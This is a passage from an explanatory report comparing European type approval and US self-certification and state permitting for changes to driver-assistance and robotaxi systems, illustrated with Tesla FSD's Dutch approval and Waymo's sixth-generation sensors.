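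A manufacturer that approves its own design faces the same uncertainty, so this uncertainty doesn't show that self-certification is safer. It suggests that an examiner should ask what evidence the company has and whether an independent expert finds it convincing, as NHTSA planned to do in AV STEP. Such a review might reveal that a company had never tested its new cameras in fog, but it would be less likely to find a fault that the company had looked for carefully and missed.

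Another weakness of approval based on prototypes is that a manufacturer might submit a carefully prepared car. NHTSA now buys its test cars from dealers, so they are the same as the ones customers get. It could reduce the risk by continuing to buy and test cars after approval, and in 2016 it considered using approval alongside the existing system.

Level 2 systems would be especially difficult to approve because their safety depends on the driver as well as the car. An examiner would have to consider whether people keep watching the road after months of uneventful driving, and whether they can take over when a camera fails. Track tests of the sensors can't measure either. In 2016 NHTSA asked manufacturers to test whether their systems kept drivers attentive, and it extended the safety assessment letter to Level 2. Since 2017 it has focused its proposals for reviewing changes on systems that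 drive themselves, although far more Americans own cars with systems they have to supervise.

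## Europe and the UN rules: where a changed system does need approval

European authorities review supervised driving systems before anyone can sell them, and manufacturers have to report later changes to the design. When Tesla wanted to offer Full Self-Driving (FSD) in Europe, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, examined it for more than 18 months before approving it on April 10, 2026. In the fall Tesla asked to reduce how far the software could exceed the speed limit, and RDW assessed that change too.

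### The steps of type approval

Most of the technical rules come from regulations that countries adopt together at the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) under a 1958 treaty. A country that applies one of these regulations accepts approvals granted under it by the other countries that apply it, so a manufacturer normally needs only one approval. The United States has not joined the treaty.

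UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers driver control assistance systems, its term for Level 2 systems. The original version took effect on September 22, 2024, and sets out these steps:

1. The manufacturer applies to one country's approval authority, describes the vehicle type and submits a representative car.
2. The authority, or a technical service (a laboratory that works for it), audits the documents and tests the system on a track and on public roads.
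3. If the type meets the requirements, the authority must approve it. Each car then carries a mark with the letter E in a circle and the number of the approving country, which is 4 for the Netherlands.
4. The authority checks before approval that the manufacturer can keep its production in line with the approved type. It normally inspects the manufacturer's controls every two years afterwards, and it can withdraw the approval.
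5. The manufacturer notifies the authority of every modification to the type.

A type is a group of cars that share, among other things, the "characteristics and design" of the assistance system. When the manufacturer reports a modification, the authority can extend the approval, with or without further tests, or decide after consulting the manufacturer that the car needs a new approval. If the change is unlikely to have appreciable adverse effects, the authority can instead treat it as a revision and reissue the affected pages of the file.

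Regulation 171 doesn't dictate which sensors to use, but the manufacturer must list every unit in the system and every variable the system senses, with each variable's working range. It must also describe what happens when a part fails, and how the car stays safe when dust, water or ice affects performance. If the system can't detect that it has reached one of its own limits, the manufacturer must satisfy the authority that this doesn't make the car unsafe. NHTSA had to ask Tesla for much of the same information about FSD after crashes in glare and dust.

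### Who decides whether an update needs approval

The authority can't examine every software release, so the manufacturer makes the first decision about whether a release needs approval. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) requires the manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for checking and recording updates, which an authority must certify. According to the legislation on EUR-Lex, the European Union made this regulation part of whole-vehicle approval because an update may affect other approved systems.

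For each update, the manufacturer has to consider three questions:

- Will any entry in the information package, the file behind the approval, have to change?
- Will the existing test results no longer cover the updated car?
- Will a change to the car's functions affect its approval?

If all three answers are no, the manufacturer can release the update without asking the authority. An update that only makes the map load faster would probably qualify. An update that let the car change lanes by itself would alter the list of features in the file and require new tests, so the manufacturer would have to ask the authority first.

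An American manufacturer makes a similar first judgment when it decides whether an update is a recall. The European manufacturer, however, must record each update's purpose, the approved systems it affects, whether the company sought approval, and whether the software passed its checks. An inspector can later use that record to find a wrong judgment.

Regulation 171 also links the software to the approval through an identification number, the R171SWIN. The manufacturer assigns it to the software relevant to that approval and issues a new number when a change leads to an extension or a new approval. The number can stay the same after a small fix, so two cars with the same number may run different software. A manufacturer that does not store the number in the car must instead declare its software versions to the authority and update the declaration when they change.

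### Tesla's application to RDW

FSD did not fit Regulation 171. In *ADAS L2 developments*, a presentation for RDW, Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026) explain that a traditional system senses, plans and acts in separate steps. An end-to-end system is one large machine-learning model that turns sensor data into driving commands. Engineers can't always hold such a model to fixed limits, and a repeated test may not give the same result.

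FSD also conflicted with the European rules in other ways. According to the Finnish transport agency, Traficom (2026), the rules already allowed hands-off driving on motorways, but FSD also allows it on other roads. FSD can match the speed of surrounding traffic when it cannot reliably determine the speed limit. Drivers could set it to exceed the detected limit by up to 50 percent, whereas Regulation 171 prohibits a default setting above the limit.

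Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law lets manufacturers seek approval for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The manufacturer must explain why the technology is incompatible with the rules, describe how the car will remain at least as safe as the rules require, and provide test results that prove it. RDW says Ford used the same article for BlueCruise, its hands-off motorway system.

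RDW tested the cars and audited Tesla's safety management and simulation tools. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing, some of it in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometers of driving with FSD in Europe. It compared FSD test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistical analysis.

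The resulting approval is provisional and at first applied only in the Netherlands, though other EU countries could choose to recognize it. It also covers only Teslas with the latest generation of hardware. Traficom counted about 6,500 of these in Finland and said Tesla had not started the procedure for older cars. In the United States, Tesla has put FSD on several generations of hardware without seeking approval for any of them.

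By December 2026, nearly a dozen other countries had accepted the Dutch approval, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Traficom had expected the vote in October, but the EU moved the meeting to December 15, according to Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). A rejection would invalidate the national approvals.

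The speed margin caused much of the opposition. In April, Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits (Vimal, 2026, *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software*). France had also objected to how FSD monitored drivers. Tesla then cut the maximum margin to 10 percent, tightened the monitoring and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving. Where the limit is 80 km/h, the highest setting fell from 120 km/h to 88 km/h.

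Tesla needed approval from the authority RDW before it could send out the revised software. Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* that Tesla requested the changes and RDW announced its approval on November 3. Gouweleeuw and Mostert say that updates to a system approved under Article 39 must also be checked for their effect on its exemptions. France said on December 4 that it would vote in favor. Jakobi (2026) reported in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission had confirmed further safety-related changes that Tesla must make before EU-wide approval.

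If the vote succeeds, the Commission must also start changing the ordinary rules to accommodate the technology. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same rules. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objects that member states are in effect making this policy behind closed doors. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*, it complains that outsiders have no formal way to question the committee or give it evidence.

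### The radar removal under European rules

Suppose a manufacturer has approval under Regulation 171 for a system with cameras and a forward radar, and wants to drop the radar halfway through a production run, as Tesla did in North America before the regulation existed.

The manufacturer must first decide whether the camera-only car still belongs to the approved type. Cars with fewer optional features can count as the same type, so a version without assisted lane changes might need no new approval. But radar is part of the system's design. Removing it changes the lists of units and sensed variables, and probably how far the car can detect things, so the manufacturer would have to notify the authority.

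The authority might answer quickly if the software had never relied on the radar. If the software had used the radar to judge the speed of traffic ahead, the authority would probably want new tests before extending the approval. The manufacturer would also have to look at automatic emergency braking, which every car with a Regulation 171 system must have and which falls under separate UN rules. If the braking used the radar too, the braking approval might need an extension.

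Under Regulation 171, the approval file states each feature's maximum speed. A manufacturer imposing a temporary restriction like Tesla's 75 mph limit on Autosteer would have to change the file to show the lower speed. To raise the limit again, it would have to return to the authority, perhaps with tests at the higher speed.

The three questions in Regulation 156 would apply to an update that switched off the radar in older cars. The old test results would probably no longer cover those cars, so the manufacturer would need to seek approval. Regulation 171 allows the manufacturer to obtain a separate approval that distinguishes software for cars already on the road from software for new ones. It also encourages the authority to avoid repeating tests.

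| Step | Europe, under Regulations 171 and 156 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First sale of the system | An authority approves the type | The manufacturer certifies the car, and no standard covers lane centering |
| Radar left out of new cars | The manufacturer notifies the authority, which decides what the change requires | The manufacturer needs no permission |
| Evidence for the new version | Revised documents, and new tests if the authority wants them | Whatever the manufacturer considers sufficient for any standard that applies |
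| Radar switched off in older cars | The manufacturer seeks approval if the update affects an approved system | The manufacturer files a recall if the update fixes a safety defect |
| Crashes after the change | The manufacturer notifies the authority of crashes with injuries or airbag deployments | The manufacturer reports certain crashes to NHTSA |
| A dangerous result | The authority can require further action or withdraw approval | NHTSA can investigate and order a recall |

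Manufacturers in Europe must also report to the authority at least once a year on how the system performs, separating results from before and after a significant change. RDW requires these reports from Tesla every month. For a camera-only version, the reports would give the authority the distance driven and the number of times the system switched itself off, which would help it compare the two sensor sets.

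### One global rule for each legal system

On June 24, 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a global technical regulation and a UN Regulation for automated driving systems. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the UN Regulation as No. 185. NHTSA said the United States voted in favor, along with China, Japan and Europe. The rules concern cars that drive themselves, so they don't apply to FSD while a driver has to supervise it.

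Both require the manufacturer to have a safety management system and a safety case, and to keep monitoring its vehicles after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) explains that the global regulation also requires validation by simulation, track tests and real-world driving.

The two regulations differ in who checks that evidence and when. The UN Regulation comes under the 1958 treaty, so it includes an approval procedure, and an authority must be satisfied with the evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. The global regulation comes under a separate 1998 agreement, which the United States has joined and which leaves each country to enforce the technical requirements through its own legal system. An American manufacturer could therefore certify that its vehicle met the requirements, and NHTSA could check afterwards.

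The 1998 agreement requires a country that votes for a global regulation to put it through its own rulemaking process and try to reach a decision promptly, but the country can decide not to adopt it. NHTSA therefore has to consider the regulation. The vote did not create a federal standard, require American companies to write a safety case, or give NHTSA power to approve vehicles before sale.

NHTSA would have trouble copying the text of the global regulation into an FMVSS. The Safety Act requires objective standards, and NHTSA wrote in July that the test procedures must also let manufacturers ensure that their vehicles comply. But two experts could reasonably disagree about whether a safety case is convincing. The agency could turn parts of the regulation into measurable tests. It might also be able to require manufacturers to keep a safety case, as one bill in Congress proposes, without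 approving it first.

A robotaxi company that replaced its lidar would probably have to notify an authority under the UN Regulation, much as it would under Regulation 171. A US standard based on the global regulation might require the company to update its safety case, but not to wait for a regulator's response.

### Is prior approval safer?

RDW has published one figure on outcomes, saying in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had covered about 24 million kilometers in the Netherlands since the approval "without any relevant incidents". That is encouraging, but the distance is too short to show much about fatal crashes. Wealthy countries typically have one road death per 100 million to 300 million vehicle kilometers, so ordinary drivers would probably also cover 24 million without one. RDW did not define a relevant incident or say how much of the distance the cars drove with the system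 on.

A comparison with American crashes would not answer the question either. RDW says the European and American versions of FSD are not comparable, and the roads and driver monitoring also differ. Prior approval kept earlier versions of FSD from ordinary European drivers, so those drivers were not exposed to the versions' faults, but they may also have had crashes that the software would have prevented.

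The European process has changed the product. The best example is the reduction in the speed margin. RDW had approved the 50 percent setting, and Dutch drivers could use it for almost seven months. Other governments pressed for the reduction. This supports having several authorities review a system, but it also shows that one authority's approval can keep a feature in use that others consider dangerous.

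Traficom asked how well a driver could grab a wheel that was already turning, and whether FSD could see far enough ahead to overtake on a winding Finnish road. No American agency has to ask such questions before a release. Traficom's overall view of the system was positive, and it said FSD often made safer decisions than a human driver.

Examiners can still miss rare faults. Even in the American phantom-braking case, there were few reports relative to the number of cars. Many owners no doubt never reported an episode, but 3,000 hours of testing might easily produce too few episodes for an examiner to recognize a pattern. An authority would have a better chance of finding such a fault in fleet data.

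Much of that data comes from the manufacturer. According to ETSC, Reuters reported in June that Tesla had given European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says it checked how Tesla collected its data and did not rely on the company alone. Outsiders have little means of judging these claims. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that the safety file remains sealed at Tesla's request.

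ETSC's *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) asked RDW whether it had known about NHTSA's investigations into FSD's handling of poor visibility and red lights, and what Tesla had done about these problems in the European version. NHTSA learned of the visibility problem from crashes on American roads. A European authority can use such findings before it approves a system, so some of the safety benefit of prior approval in Europe may depend on Americans using the software first.

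How much harm the delay did depends on how much FSD improves safety. RDW says FSD contributes to road safety when drivers use it correctly. ETSC replies that research has found no convincing evidence that assisted driving prevents crashes beyond those that automatic braking and lane-keeping already prevent. If RDW is right, some people may have been hurt during the 18 months of testing in crashes that FSD would have avoided, but if ETSC is right, Tesla mostly lost sales and its customers some convenience.

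Approval delays matter more when a car on the road has a dangerous fault. After a faulty update in October 2021, Tesla switched off automatic braking in some American cars within hours. In Europe, switching it off could affect an approved system, so Tesla might have needed an authority's agreement first. Returning to the previous software would probably have been easier, because the existing approval already covered it.

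## A robotaxi with new sensors: state permits and other federal agencies

A robotaxi company that can change its sensors without asking NHTSA may still need a state's permission to put the changed vehicles into service. Two other federal agencies also regulate the radar and lidar devices themselves. Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary and the leading American operator of driverless taxis, made such a change in 2026, when it introduced a vehicle with 17 fewer sensors than the old one.

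### From 40 sensors to 23

Waymo introduced the fifth generation of its driving system in March 2020 on the Jaguar I-PACE, an electric car. Waymo (2020) described a lidar with a 360-degree view, short-range lidars at four points around the sides, cameras and radar. According to Waymo (2024), the sixth generation has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. It first entered service on the Ojai, a four-seat minivan that Waymo builds with Zeekr, part of the Chinese carmaker Geely.

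The older camera count below comes from 9to5Google's *Waymo’s 6th-generation hardware has a ‘significantly reduced cost’*. Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver* gives the same number and reports a total reduction of 42 percent.

| | Fifth generation (Jaguar I-PACE) | Sixth generation (Ojai) |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras | 29 | 13 |
| Lidars | 5 | 4 |
| Radars | 6 | 6 |
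| Total | 40 | 23 |

Waymo (2026) explains that its new 17-megapixel cameras can cover the surroundings with fewer units, and that lidar and radar take over when a camera's view is limited. Unlike Tesla in 2021, Waymo kept every type of sensor it had been using. It also supports the new system by citing nearly 200 million driverless miles, which it drove with earlier hardware. Those miles are good evidence of Waymo's experience but weaker evidence of how well 13 cameras replace 29.

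By August 2024 Waymo was testing the new sensors on public roads. In February 2026 it announced that it was starting to operate the Ojai without a driver, at first for employees and their guests. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Deploy Robotaxi Built With Zeekr to Expand Public Rides* (2026) reported on May 28 that selected members of the public would get rides in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Those rides were free because Waymo did not yet have permission to charge for them, according to Newmobility.news' *Waymo unleashes its Swedish-Chinese Zeekr robotaxi in San Francisco* (2026). Waymo received that permission on August 14. Five days later the Ojai was open to all riders in the three cities, according to Washenko's *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (2026).

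### Where federal power stops

California's regulations follow the usual division between NHTSA, which regulates vehicles, and the states, which regulate their operation. *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 228.00* acknowledges that manufacturers certify their vehicles under the federal Safety Act and prohibits anyone from deploying an autonomous vehicle in California except as the state permits.

Section 30103 of the U.S. Code bars states from setting a different standard, including through permits, for any aspect of performance that a federal standard covers. California could not, for example, demand a wider rear-view image than FMVSS No. 111 does. But no federal standard covers how well an automated system drives, so a state can ask for evidence of driving performance before it allows a driverless vehicle on its roads. Congress could pass a bill to override such state rules.

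### What California requires

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on April 28, 2026. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) sets out three stages. A company tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. It must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and prepare a safety case.

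California's regulation, *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, requires the DMV to approve a complete application if the DMV is satisfied that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case. It relies on the manufacturer to certify that the vehicles comply with the federal standards or to provide proof of an exemption.

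Once a company has a deployment permit, it must file an amended application and wait for approval before it makes a change that would:

- let the vehicle operate at a different SAE level
- let it use a different type of road, such as freeways
- raise its maximum speed by more than 15 mph
- let it operate in a different area
- remove a restriction on the permit, such as one for fog or snow
- add a different make or model of vehicle
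- alter its days or hours of operation

The application costs $3,275 and must include an updated safety case. The company also has to complete 25,000 autonomous test miles across the roads and conditions where it intends to operate. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* has nearly the same list of changes for companies that test without a driver.

Smaller changes have lighter requirements. A company that adds another car of an approved model to its test fleet files a revised application and pays a $70 fee. It has 10 business days to report new contact details. If a change to its test vehicles materially affects how police or firefighters should deal with them, the company must submit a revised plan before operating the vehicles.

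Neither list mentions sensors. Waymo says it can rearrange its sixth-generation sensors to fit other vehicles, including the Hyundai Ioniq 5. It would need an amended permit to deploy the Ioniq in California, even if the sensors were identical to the Ojai's. If Waymo instead took a camera off every Ojai, none of the seven items would apply, as long as the vehicles kept to the same roads, speeds, hours and conditions.

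The rules still affect many sensor upgrades indirectly, because companies often install better sensors to do something new. Waymo designed the sixth generation partly for harsh winter weather. If a permit ruled out driving in snow, Waymo would need approval to lift that restriction and would have to show in its updated safety case that the sensors work in snow. A company that removes a sensor just to save money is less likely to need approval, although its vehicles may become worse at detecting hazards.

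The DMV may suspend a permit if information in the manufacturer's application changes and the manufacturer does not report the change within 10 business days. A safety case can include a description of the hardware, so an unreported sensor change might be grounds for suspension. But the suspension provision refers to the section on amended applications, which does not mention sensors, so the DMV could read the provision more narrowly.

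Routine software updates aren't on the list either. When a company identifies its test vehicles to the DMV, it must give the version of the driving software in each, but the rules set out no approval process for later versions. California is stricter about updates that owners fail to install. A manufacturer must not let a customer's autonomous car drive itself until the car has the safety and map updates that the manufacturer has validated and released.

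Fifty cars driving 100 miles a day would complete the required 25,000 test miles in five days. That much driving could expose a sensor fault that occurs every few hundred miles, but it is far too little to show whether a new sensor set makes fatal crashes more or less common. The decision therefore depends heavily on the safety case and how closely the DMV examines it.

### After the permit

The DMV has better data than NHTSA for comparing two sensor sets once both are in service. Robotaxi companies must report every quarter how many miles each vehicle drove autonomously. They must also report, by vehicle, each time a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to retrieve it or drive it away. From these reports, the DMV could calculate how often Ojais and Jaguars get stuck per mile. It would have to allow for differences in where they drive, since a vehicle that spends more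 time downtown or on freeways meets different problems.

A federal recall can also affect a company's permit in California. A company that reports a safety defect in its driving system to NHTSA must send the DMV a copy the same day. The DMV may immediately suspend the affected vehicles' permission to operate while the recall is open. Under the 2026 rules, it can also restrict a company's area, hours, road types or fleet size without suspending the whole permit.

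In November 2026 the DMV ordered Waymo to stop driving on California freeways. Waymo said the stoppage followed "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on Highway 101, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways* (2026). Waymo did not blame the new sensors in that explanation. The order shows that a state that controls permission to operate can act much faster than NHTSA can order a recall.

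### What Waymo had to file

Waymo needed approval from two California agencies. The DMV decides whether an autonomous vehicle may operate on public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates companies that carry passengers and decides whether they may charge fares.

On November 21, 2025, the DMV approved a much larger deployment area for Waymo. CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* described it as the entire Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border. The DMV's announcement also listed the approved vehicle types, according to heise online's *Autonomous Cars*. The news aggregator Particle News gives them as the Jaguar I-PACE and the Zeekr RT, as the Ojai was then called. If that list is right, Waymo had the DMV's permission to deploy the Ojai about six months before the public first rode in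 it.

The DMV made that decision under an older version of its rule on amendments, *Section 228.10* of the California Code of Regulations. The DMV added the requirements for an updated safety case and 25,000 test miles the following April. A company introducing a new model now would have to meet both.

Waymo then asked the CPUC for permission through two filings, Advice Letter 0004 and a supplement. They included an updated Passenger Safety Plan, which explains how a company will protect people riding without a driver. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the approval letter of August 14, says the updated plan accompanied both the larger operating area and the new vehicle. The commission describes the Ojai as a vehicle the DMV had approved, so it apparently left the judgment about the driving system to the DMV.

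The approval also allowed Waymo to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo receives permission to offer rides in Sacramento and San Diego*). It came nearly nine months after the DMV approved the larger area. Some of that time may reflect when Waymo chose to apply, so it isn't a reliable measure of how long California takes.

### Arizona's lighter rules

The trade site Carrier Atlas describes California's approach as more prescriptive than those of at least 26 other states. Arizona, where Waymo serves Phoenix, requires much less. Under section 28-9702 of the Arizona Revised Statutes, a company that wants to operate without human drivers gives the state transportation department a written statement and a plan for dealing with police. In the statement, the company acknowledges that its vehicles comply with applicable federal law, can obey traffic laws and can reach a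 safe condition if the driving system fails. The vehicles must also have the usual title, registration and insurance.

The Arizona statute sets no minimum test mileage and doesn't require the state to approve a safety case. Waymo could therefore introduce the Ojai in Phoenix without first persuading a state examiner that 23 sensors were enough. Much like NHTSA, Arizona relies mainly on the company's assurances and on its own power to act after something goes wrong.

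Waymo opened the Ojai to selected riders, and later to everyone, at the same time in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. California's stricter rules therefore didn't make its residents wait longer than people in Phoenix, but the rules may have delayed the launch in all three cities if Waymo preferred to start everywhere at once.

### Why supervised cars need no permit

California's permits cover Levels 3 to 5 and exclude driver assistance. A customer using Full Self-Driving under supervision doesn't need a DMV permit, and Tesla doesn't need one to sell the car or to change its sensors.

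A robotaxi prototype needs a testing permit even with a test driver behind the wheel, because the rules include vehicles designed with the goal of reaching Level 3 or above. When the DMV decides whether a car counts as autonomous, it can look beyond the manufacturer's own label and consider demonstrations of the technology and reports from other regulators and the press.

The DMV has some control over how manufacturers describe Level 2 cars. A manufacturer may not advertise a car as autonomous unless the car meets the state's definition and the manufacturer holds a permit. This restricts what Tesla can claim about a camera-only car but doesn't set a minimum for how well the cameras must work.

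### Radar as a radio transmitter

A radar sends out radio waves, so the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates it as a transmitter. Part 95 of title 47 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers vehicle radars that use frequencies between 76 and 81 gigahertz. A manufacturer must have such a radar certified before selling it. Unlike a car's safety certification, which the carmaker issues itself, radar certification requires outside approval. An independent body authorized by the FCC reviews the manufacturer's test results and grants the certification.

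The tests check whether the radar stays within its band and power limits, and measure how much stray energy it emits at other frequencies. The rules also limit people's exposure to radio waves. The tests don't cover how the car's software uses the radar's data, so a radar can pass even if the software ignores the stopped trucks it detects.

Part 2 of the same title explains what happens when a manufacturer changes a certified radar:

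- A higher maximum power, or a change to the basic circuits that set the frequency or modulate the signal, needs a new certification.
- If another change makes the radar's reported emissions worse but still within the limits, the manufacturer must submit new test results and wait for acceptance before selling the altered version.
- If a change doesn't make the reported characteristics worse, the manufacturer doesn't have to file anything.

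Software can also need FCC approval if it changes the signal a radar transmits, but normally not if it only interprets the echoes. Waymo says its sixth-generation radar uses new algorithms to perform better in rain and snow. If they affect only how the system processes the returning signal, the FCC has no reason to examine them. Removing a radar altogether, as Tesla did, needs no FCC approval because it leaves the car with one fewer transmitter.

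### Lidar as a laser product

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates radiation from electronic products, including lidar. Its laser standard (21 CFR 1040.10) classifies products by how much laser radiation can reach a person. Manufacturers generally design automotive lidars for Class 1, the least hazardous class, because pedestrians may look straight at them.

Many lidars sweep a beam across the scene, so it rests on any one point only briefly. If the scanning mechanism jammed, the beam could keep striking the same eye. The standard therefore limits people's exposure to the radiation allowed for the product's class, even if a failure changes the scan's speed or width.

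The FDA's system is closer to NHTSA's than to the FCC's. The manufacturer tests the lidar, certifies that it meets the standard and labels it. It must also send the FDA a report before selling the product, but the agency doesn't have to approve the design first. If the manufacturer later modifies the model in a way that affects the radiation or how the product complies, it may have to file a supplementary report, depending partly on how hazardous the laser inside is.

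Waymo says it redesigned how its sixth-generation lidar illuminates a scene. The FDA's laser rules address that kind of change because it may alter the light that reaches people. They don't address the reduction from five lidars to four, so the FDA would not assess whether the remaining four can still detect, for example, a child stepping out from behind a parked car.

New cars also need an emissions certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before they can go on sale, which is a likely source of the belief that the federal government approves cars.
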